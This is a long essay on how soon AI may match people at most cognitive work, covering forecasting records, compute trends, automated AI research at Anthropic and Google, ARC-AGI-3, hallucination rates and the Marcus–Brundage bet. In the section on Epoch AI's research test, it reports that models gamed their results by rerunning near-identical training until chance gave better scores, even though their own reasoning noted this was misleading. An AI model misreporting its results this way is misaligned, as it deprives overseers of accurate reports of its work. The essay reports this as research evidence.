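Skill at predicting benchmarks does not seem to carry over to predicting when AI will outperform people at everything. In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the year's results about as well as people who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that two forecasters can agree about future scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, differ in this way. A high score on RE-Bench, for example, is open to interpretation because its problems are tidy and give quick feedback, while a real AI research project can involve millions of lines of code.

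The 2022 tournament supports the same conclusion. Participants' accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their views about long-term risks. Those views concerned catastrophe rather than jobs, but the difficulty is similar. Even the tournament's combined forecasts were no more accurate than a simple extension of existing trends, and there is no comparable trend to extend for all paid work, because nobody has years of measurements showing how much of it machines do better than people.

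Forecasting itself is an example of both problems. ForecastBench is a benchmark that compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) gives median dates for AI to beat the human baseline of 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. The survey came out in February 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by July the Forecasting Research Institute had announced that AI was probably level with skilled human forecasters on the benchmark. The survey's dates therefore look too late, although matching skilled forecasters is easier than beating them.

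Yet many of the superforecasters who gave early dates had also said that an AI win would not mean much, because so many of the questions concern weather, sport and financial data. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in stressing this. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, is far more impressed by AI forecasters but still thinks researchers need to find out how their success declines on less conventional questions.

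The record justifies earlier dates for work that resembles the tests, such as mathematics and programming. But it is weaker evidence than the number of misses suggests, because a model that improves at one mathematics benchmark tends to improve at the others, so several of the misses reflect the same improvement. None of the tests involved roofing or nursing. The date for all paid work depends on the task that takes AI longest to master, so forecasts of that date could avoid being too late even if forecasts for mathematics were decades too late.

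More relevant results will come in 2030, when the tournament's next questions can be scored. One is what share of people in rich countries will be working or looking for work. Another is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and superforecasters 1 per cent.

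## The view that AI will match people at most cognitive work within a few years

People who expect AI to match human workers at most cognitive work by about 2030 argue mainly from trends that are already measurable. Their case has four steps:

1. AI becomes more capable at a fairly steady rate as developers use more computing power and better algorithms.
2. The cost of any given level of ability falls quickly, so what AI can do only at great expense today will soon be cheap.
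3. AI agents complete longer and longer pieces of work without help.
4. AI now does part of the research that produces better AI, so the first three trends should speed up.

They conclude that AI will soon do all of AI research, and that these automated researchers will then work out how AI can do most other cognitive work. Someone could accept the first three steps and still expect the remaining progress to take twenty years, but the fourth step leads many people who hold this view to expect it to take only two or three.

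### Capability and cost

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by Google DeepMind researchers, divides the growth in "effective compute" into three parts. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms need only about a third of the computing for the same performance. Together, these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which the report rounds down to ten. Three more years at that rate would multiply it by 1,000.

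Effective compute is an input, and a tenfold rise in it may bring only a small gain in ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, run by the research group Epoch AI, tries to measure the gain itself. It combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* A plain average would be misleading, because few models have taken every test and an old test stops being informative once every new model gets nearly full marks. Epoch AI instead estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark at the same time. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

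score = σ(a × (Cₘ − D_b))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply that benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch AI can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link them.

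Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, just behind the leaders (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, five points above the previous record. The scale has no natural zero, so percentage comparisons between scores are meaningless. No one knows what score a model would need to do a typical office job.

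Progress has also sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked which best predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new technique can therefore speed up progress even if AI does none of the research.

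Falling costs are also strong evidence for this view. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has been falling about thirteenfold a year. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test fell much faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. Genewein and colleagues more cautiously project that computing costs will fall fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

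The price of existing AI abilities is falling, so if AI can do a job at all, its cost is unlikely to protect human workers for long. But falling prices don't show when AI will gain new abilities. Genewein and colleagues also point out that more advanced systems might need far more computing power, which would keep the newest abilities expensive.

The third step depends mostly on METR's time horizons. In their April forecast, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimated that the time horizon was doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow from about three hours in May 2026 to a working month by spring 2028. The newsletter Understanding AI objects that METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, unlike much of what people do at work.

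### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has turned these trends into a model with dated milestones. Three of them matter here:

- **Automated Coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** an AI company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI.
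- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The first milestone is less demanding than it may sound, because it compares having only AI with having only people. A company could reach it and still want both. Only the third milestone covers cognitive work in general, and it requires more than matching ordinary workers at most of that work.

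The original model used METR's time horizons to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive. Its weakness was that nobody knew how long a horizon such a coder would need. In April, Kokotajlo cut his own estimate of that horizon from three years to one after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. In August, the group added two other inputs, AI companies' revenue and how many times faster engineers code with AI.

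Lifland and colleagues explain the speed-up method with a simple version that uses three of Kokotajlo's median estimates: AI made engineers twice as fast in August 2026, the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months, and an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

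The date depends heavily on the starting speed-up. A METR study had found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 makes the date later, about May 2029. Starting from 4, the average Anthropic's staff reported in April, makes it earlier, about September 2027.

The forecasts moved earlier with each update in 2026:

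| Forecast | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before April | Automated Coder, median | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April | Automated Coder, median | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August | Automated Coder, median | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The November row is for a harder milestone, so the dates understate the last change. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's August forecast for the Automated Coder was extremely wide, with a 10 per cent chance of it arriving by June 2027 and a 10 per cent chance of it not arriving until after October 2070. In November, Lifland and colleagues put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. All these forecasts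 assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

The group used several methods in November. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, while extending the speed-ups that staff reported gave mid-2028. The full model, restricted to runs that matched the latest estimate of AI's effect on progress, gave February 2027. The agreement between these results counts for less because most of the methods rely on data from one company, Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues also say that one report by METR influenced them more than anything else.

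### How much AI is speeding up Anthropic

That report is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind this conclusion, which come mainly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

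| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

Lifland and colleagues' factor of 1.7 is based on METR's guess that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, since 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which is added to the baseline of 1. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

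Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public data are more ambiguous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Anthropic's unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

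If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Suppose better algorithms normally provide 60 per cent of progress and more training compute provides 40. To double the total without extra compute, algorithms must provide 160, so they must improve about 2.7 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where experiments and labour matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to do about seven times as much work. Cotra also allows for ideas getting harder to find, which raises her estimate to very roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

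Other measures of researchers' productivity give much lower figures. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers typically thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and made them 3 times as fast. Anthropic's engineers probably use AI more heavily and have better models, so both results could be right.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The company's October securities filing put the third-quarter figure at over 45 times. METR (2026) shows that the eightfold figure fits two very different situations. AI may have made coding more than 20 times faster, and researchers spent the time saved on other bottlenecks. Or the speedup may have been only moderate, but extra code was valuable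 enough that engineers wrote much more of it.

The share of the acceleration due to AI is also in dispute. METR ruled out training compute as the main cause, but companies use computing power for experiments too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

Under this formula, making software progress 2.7 times faster takes about six times as much labour if experimental compute stays the same, but only 2.7 times as much if compute grows in proportion to labour. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand both together, and that AI would then account for less than half of the acceleration. If so, the acceleration is still real, but sustaining it depends more on buying chips.

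### Evidence that AI research is harder to automate

Google, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The new model scored above the company's previous trend, but Google attributed this to more computing and organisational investment. In an interview the next month, however, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International.

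Google's result doesn't refute METR's, because Anthropic may be further ahead in using AI for research. But it does show that having AI write most of the code is not enough to speed up progress noticeably.

Epoch AI tested whether AI could do a whole research project by itself (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Researchers gave two models 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and asked each to invent a better way of training a language model. They compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. The method from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced a method that did not improve performance.

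Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, even though their own reasoning identified this as misleading. A human researcher would have had to check everything, which would use up some of the time saved. Newer models whose training data probably included the human method did better but still did not match its results, so the models had trouble carrying out good ideas as well as coming up with them.

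The test covers only one task, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better on it than models from a year earlier would have. The result is also compatible with METR's, because METR studied people working with AI while Epoch AI studied AI working alone, and a tool can greatly speed up a researcher without being able to replace one. The test is a reason to doubt that the Superhuman AI Researcher had nearly arrived by autumn 2026, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI is speeding up research.

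Even a large speed-up might not feed on itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any more researchers or computing power. In their model, this happens if

(return to research) × (extra research effort per index point) × (index points gained from better algorithms) > 1

They estimate the first term at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been roughly tripling each year. The third term is about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's index for each 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index must make research at least 15 per cent more productive.

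To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff had reported in April. AI had gained 16 index points since early 2025, when its effect on engineers was unclear. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, well below the threshold of 15, and the researchers think even the fourfold figure is an overestimate. But they also think the gain per point has been rising, so progress could pass the threshold later. They published the calculation in September, before METR's report.

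Several bottlenecks could hold the return down. One is experiments, which used about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, far more than final training runs. If AI produces ideas ten times faster but the company can't test them any faster, most will have to wait. AI may also improve only some parts of the process. Suppose training a model has two stages that cost the same. If AI makes one free and can't improve the other, the total cost halves and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but its analysis of bottlenecks is redacted.

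### From AI research to other cognitive work

Even if AI comes to do all AI research, the conclusion that it will soon match people at most cognitive work depends on at least three more premises. Research must remain productive for long enough, despite limits on chips, experiments and data. The improvements must help with more than AI research. AI must also be able to learn to do work whose results are slow or difficult to judge.

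Cunningham and colleagues address the second premise by distinguishing narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for AI research to keep accelerating. Computers could therefore become superhuman at programming, mathematics and making training more efficient while progress in less self-contained work remained slow. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term.

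The third premise is probably the hardest to defend. An AI researcher can change a training method, run it and see the score within hours or days. A manager who reorganises a department may not know for two years whether it was a good idea, and even then other causes may explain the result. Faster computers don't shorten that wait. Developers also have much less data on such decisions than on programs that either run or fail.

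The best reply is that people also have little feedback to learn from. No manager has reorganised a thousand departments, yet some become good at it by applying what they have learned elsewhere. If automated researchers found a way for AI to learn from a few examples as efficiently as people do, scarce feedback would be much less of an obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues accept that a narrow system might discover such a method while working to improve its benchmark scores. The inference therefore depends heavily on whether AI research can find such a method, and success at making current training methods faster is only indirect evidence that it can.

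Lifland and colleagues evidently expect skill at AI research to transfer quickly to other work, since they give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a substantial chance of arriving in the same year as the Superhuman AI Researcher. The claim that AI will match people at most cognitive work doesn't require AI that capable, and could be true even if AI failed to learn management.

### What AI companies' employees have said together

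In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. The statement says that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", and that there is a real risk of AI advancing too fast for people to understand or control. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development.

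The signatories reported what companies believe about automating AI research and said it is hard to predict how much this would accelerate progress. They did not say that AI will match people at most cognitive work, and they gave no dates. They asked for the means to slow down if necessary, not for an immediate pause. Someone who gave rapid acceleration a one-in-ten chance could reasonably have signed.

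Some signatories went further in personal comments. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, wrote that leading companies are "very close" to AI that can exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. The statement is good evidence that many people at these companies, including some of the most senior, take rapid acceleration seriously. It can't show how many of their colleagues agree, because people chose whether to sign and nobody recorded the views of those who didn't.

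## The view that current methods lack something essential

Many researchers accept that machines can in principle match people, but doubt that systems built on large language models will do so without new ideas. About three quarters of respondents to the AAAI's 2025 survey thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The best-known proponents of this view disagree about what is missing.

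| Person | What current systems lack |
| --- | --- |
| Yann LeCun | A model of the physical world, which text alone can't supply |
| Gary Marcus | Explicit, dependable models of how things work |
| François Chollet | The ability to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently |
| Joscha Bach | Good reasoning from a small system that has read little |
| Ben Goertzel | A creative spark |

Marcus and Chollet also differ over the value of language models. Marcus called them a "dress rehearsal" for AGI in December 2025, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). Chollet was harsher, arguing in 2024 that OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years because the industry had become absorbed in language models, a remark repeated in Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (2026).

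AGI could require a new idea and still be close. In February 2025, Marcus wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI despite roughly half a trillion dollars of investment. AI has improved enormously since then, but much of the gain came from reasoning models and agents with tools, so Marcus could be right about pure scaling and still have been wrong to expect slow progress. Genewein and colleagues think AI development might continue without major blockers until at least 2030, but that the current approach might equally reach its limits by then.

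### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet's tests are the most direct attempt to measure one of these gaps. In the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling in every enclosed shape. The test taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People find the puzzles easy. Two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and each task in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two members of the public.

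ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games:

1. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of possible actions, with no instructions.
2. By trying actions, the player discovers what they do.
3. The player works out what counts as winning.
4. After each completed level, the next one combines the same mechanics in a harder way.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the test's technical report, gives

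level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 115 per cent

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Restarting a level counts as an action, but thinking does not. *Schema* (2026) notes that later levels carry more weight and that only 25 of the 135 games are public. ARC Prize bases its main scores on 55 games that it keeps private, so that developers can't train a model on the answers.

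Earlier in 2026, leading models scored almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. GPT-6 Astra did far better in September, when ARC Prize tested it at six levels of reasoning effort, both in the standard set-up and with an adapter.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | With the adapter |
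| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard set-up, Astra keeps only its own notes from one request to the next. The adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations so that Astra can reuse earlier work. With the adapter, even the lowest setting beat the best standard result by 34 points. Astra's main difficulty in the standard set-up therefore seems to have been keeping track of its work rather than understanding the games.

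The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for relying on the 99.9 per cent figure. The standard set-up is fairer for comparing models, because every developer's model gets the same minimal software. But the adapter is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, because people don't forget their reasoning after every move. ARC Prize now reports scores from both, though it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up.

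ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set its human baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Leaving out the people who gave up probably makes the baseline harder to beat. Astra, at maximum effort with the adapter, needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. This contradicted the testers' expectation that people would remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

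Astra was much more expensive than a person. The run in which it scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if it played each of the 55 games once. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

ARC Prize doesn't call the result AGI. When it launched the test, it warned that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games are small, have fixed rules and always respond to an action in the same way. Toby Walsh writes in Information Age that the test measures only one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt to new problems.

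### Learning from few examples

Language models learn in two ways. The first is training, which requires an enormous amount of text. After training, a model can also pick up a pattern from a few examples in a conversation, without any change to its internal numbers.

Critics often contrast the first kind of learning with how people learn. The subtitle of *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, for instance, is a question about how teenagers learn to drive 10,000 times faster than Waymo, the robotaxi company. Teenagers can do this partly because they have already spent more than 15 years watching things move. If those years don't count as driving practice, it is hard to say that all of a model's training should count as practice for a new game.

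Astra's result is about the second kind of learning. It refutes the claim that language models can't master an unfamiliar task in a few attempts, at least when the task is small and its rules never change. It doesn't address Bach's objection that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. For an employer, that objection matters mainly in jobs with few written records, because a model that needs a lot of training data may never get enough about them.

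### Learning after training

A model's internal numbers normally stay fixed once training ends. If a user explains how a firm formats its invoices, the model can follow the explanation in that conversation but won't have it in the next one. Developers could keep training the model on what it learns from users, but new training tends to overwrite some of what the model learned before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

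Most developers get around the problem by letting the model keep notes, an approach Hendrycks and Brockman disagree about. The ARC-AGI-3 results show roughly how much information notes can lose. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7 per cent when it relied on its own notes and 98.6 per cent when it also kept its reasoning. Its notes were unusually precise, according to ARC Prize, but they still left out a lot that it needed.

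Other add-ons work more like an acquired skill. In a more advanced set-up that let Astra run code, it wrote new tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding a path, then added programs for combat and for predicting patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize's human players had no such tools, so the comparison with them wasn't fair, but a worker who built up a library of working programs would ordinarily be said to have learned something useful.

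Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, announced a benchmark in November that includes this kind of learning (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In it, a language model controls a simulated humanoid robot. The model practises each task five times, keeps only the notes and code it has written, and then tries it in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

Such add-ons can make up for a model's inability to keep learning when the system can write down what it needs to remember. They are much less likely to replace what workers learn but can't explain, such as a nurse's sense that a patient looks worse than yesterday. The models themselves still don't learn continually, but this no longer shows that an AI system can't improve with practice. A game of ARC-AGI-3 is very short compared with a career, though, and nobody has shown that a system's notes stay useful after years of additions.

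### Models of the world

LeCun has long argued that a system trained to predict words learns how people describe the world rather than how it works. A person catching a falling glass predicts where it will be without using words. LeCun therefore wants AI to learn from video and other sensory data, and to plan by predicting the consequences of actions.

Marcus instead wants a symbolic model that states explicitly what objects exist and what rules they follow. Astra produced such models while playing ARC-AGI-3. It invented a compact notation for the position of each object, the effect of each control and the order of its planned moves. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" but said the key question was how robust the ability is.

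Both sides can take some credit for this. Marcus was right that explicit models would help, but many people took his argument to mean that language models would never build them. OpenAI has not disclosed how it achieved this, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra needed a new method or just more of the old ones.

A model of a grid with a few fixed rules is also far simpler than a model of a kitchen. Even on the grids, seeing may be harder than reasoning. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that how well AI does at ARC-AGI-3 depends on perception, not planning. There is some evidence that language models can deal with real objects too. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75 on an early test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*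 (2026). The firm says the best models can now do most of the test's basic tasks, and it is adding harder ones. The claim that language models can't represent a world at all is out of date, but LeCun's narrower claim about the physical world is still open.

### Knowing what one does not know

A worker who says "I don't know" is often more useful than one who invents an answer. Language models tend to guess because developers usually train and test them in ways that reward correct answers but not admissions of ignorance. Researchers call the resulting false statements hallucinations.

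Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how often this happens on factual questions about business, law, health and other subjects. It defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions left unanswered)

This is the share of the model's failures that were wrong answers, not the share of all its answers that were wrong. The difference matters because a model that knows a lot has few failures. The table combines the firm's October and November results, including those in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The figures marked "about" follow from the firm's net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

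| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, per 100 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 4% | About 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 11% | About 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 65 | 50% | About 17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | – | 55% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | About 57% | About 12 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 59% | – |

Fable 5.2 guesses far more readily than Opus 5.5, yet it gives fewer wrong answers because it knows more. Compared with Argon, it gives 31 more right answers and about 10 more wrong ones per 100 questions. If leaving a question blank does no harm, Fable is the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right one does good. A wrong answer may do that much harm in a hospital, but not in a brainstorming session. A low rate of guessing is not a sign of intelligence, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has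 a rate of only 8 per cent.

The wide range shows that heavy guessing is avoidable in language models. OpenAI also cut its models' guessing rate from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra while slightly improving accuracy. But GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more often than its predecessor did.

A low error rate doesn't prove that a model can tell what it knows. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that most past gains in accuracy came from teaching models more facts, not from making them better at recognising their limits. They distinguish calibration from the ability to tell correct answers from errors. A model that says it is 60 per cent sure of every answer, and gets 60 per cent right, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the errors because it is the same for every answer.

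Without that second skill, called discrimination, a model can avoid errors only by also withholding right answers. In a simulation with a typical level of discrimination, Yona and colleagues found that cutting errors from 25 to 5 per cent meant discarding 52 per cent of the right answers. Argon may have withheld right answers too. Only about 4 per cent of the answers it gave were wrong, but Artificial Analysis does not report how many questions it left blank despite having the right answer.

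Yona and colleagues would rather have models express how sure they are than choose between answering and staying silent. They say search tools don't remove the problem, because an agent that can't recognise its own ignorance won't know when to look something up. They also conjecture that models may never separate truth from error perfectly. That is plausible, but people can't do it either, and without human scores on the same questions, the hallucination rates can't show whether models are worse at this than the professionals they might replace.

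A reliable system also has to understand what the user is asking for. Mowshowitz (2026) finds in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's judgement, though Mowshowitz reports that most feedback on the model was negative. An employer might reasonably prefer a system that solves fewer hard problems but does what it was asked.

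### Originality

Critics have often argued that language models can only recombine existing ideas, because they learn by predicting text that people have already written. AI's solutions to famous open problems in mathematics have refuted the strong version of this claim, since nobody had written those proofs down. Genewein and colleagues list other new results, including faster algorithms for multiplying matrices.

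These successes don't rule out a weaker version of this view. In most of them, AI answered questions that people had already posed, in fields where a computer or an expert can check the answer. Marcus expects Astra to do best in such fields and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks. But models can also fall short when results are easy to check. When Epoch AI asked two models to invent a better training method, every attempt received a clear score, yet both models fell far short of the method people had invented.

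Goertzel told Musser that Astra works faster than Goertzel but does nothing he couldn't do alone, and that it lacks a creative spark. This may be a good reason not to call it AGI, but it is a weaker reason to expect people to keep their jobs, because most employers would pay for ordinary work done faster and more cheaply.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Marcus has also said in advance what would count as success. In December 2024, he and Miles Brundage agreed on ten tasks and a bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if not, Brundage will give $20,000. A panel of judges will decide. The bet leaves out physical tasks. AI may use about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort on each task, but ten entirely separate systems would not count.

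No judges have ruled yet, so the last column of the table is only an assessment of the evidence.

| Task | Evidence by late 2026 | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes | Some models accept video, which shows little about understanding | Unclear |
| Read a new novel and answer questions beyond its literal text | Some models can take in a whole novel at once | Plausible |
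| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventions | Several leading models still guess often | Unclear |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Astra mastered ARC-AGI-3, but its games are simple | Partly shown |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Agents can look cases up, but models still guess | Unclear |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description | AI translated a 500,000-line program in under two weeks, but had the original to copy | Not shown |
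| Write Pulitzer-quality books | No comparable result | Not shown |
| Write Oscar-quality screenplays | No comparable result | Not shown |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-quality discoveries | Major mathematical proofs, which may not count as paradigm-shifting | Arguable |
| Turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | AI has done this for many new proofs; the suggested test is 20 papers out of 20 | Close |

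Marcus predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes him as writing, on the day Astra came out, that no AI had succeeded at any of them as far as he knew. His assessment now looks too strict for mathematical proofs, though nobody has run the agreed test.

Soon after the bet began, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning. Brundage needs AI to do at least eight of the ten tasks, so it must manage at least one of the Pulitzer-quality books, the Oscar-quality screenplays and the Nobel-quality discoveries. Marcus could therefore win even if AI could do the other seven, including every task that the two men expect of an ordinary adult.

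## The view that human-level AI is impossible or the idea is confused

Most critics of current methods accept that some machine could match people. A smaller group of philosophers, mathematicians and cognitive scientists argues that no machine could, or that nobody could find the right program in a realistic amount of time. Others think the question has no clear meaning.

### The argument from the brain

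The main reason to think human-level AI is possible is that a physical object, the human brain, already has human-level intelligence. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives the argument three premises:

1. The brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways.
2. People will eventually be able to emulate this machine, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves.
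3. Such an emulation would be human-level AI.

It follows that human-level AI will arrive within centuries, unless a disaster or a decision not to build it gets in the way.

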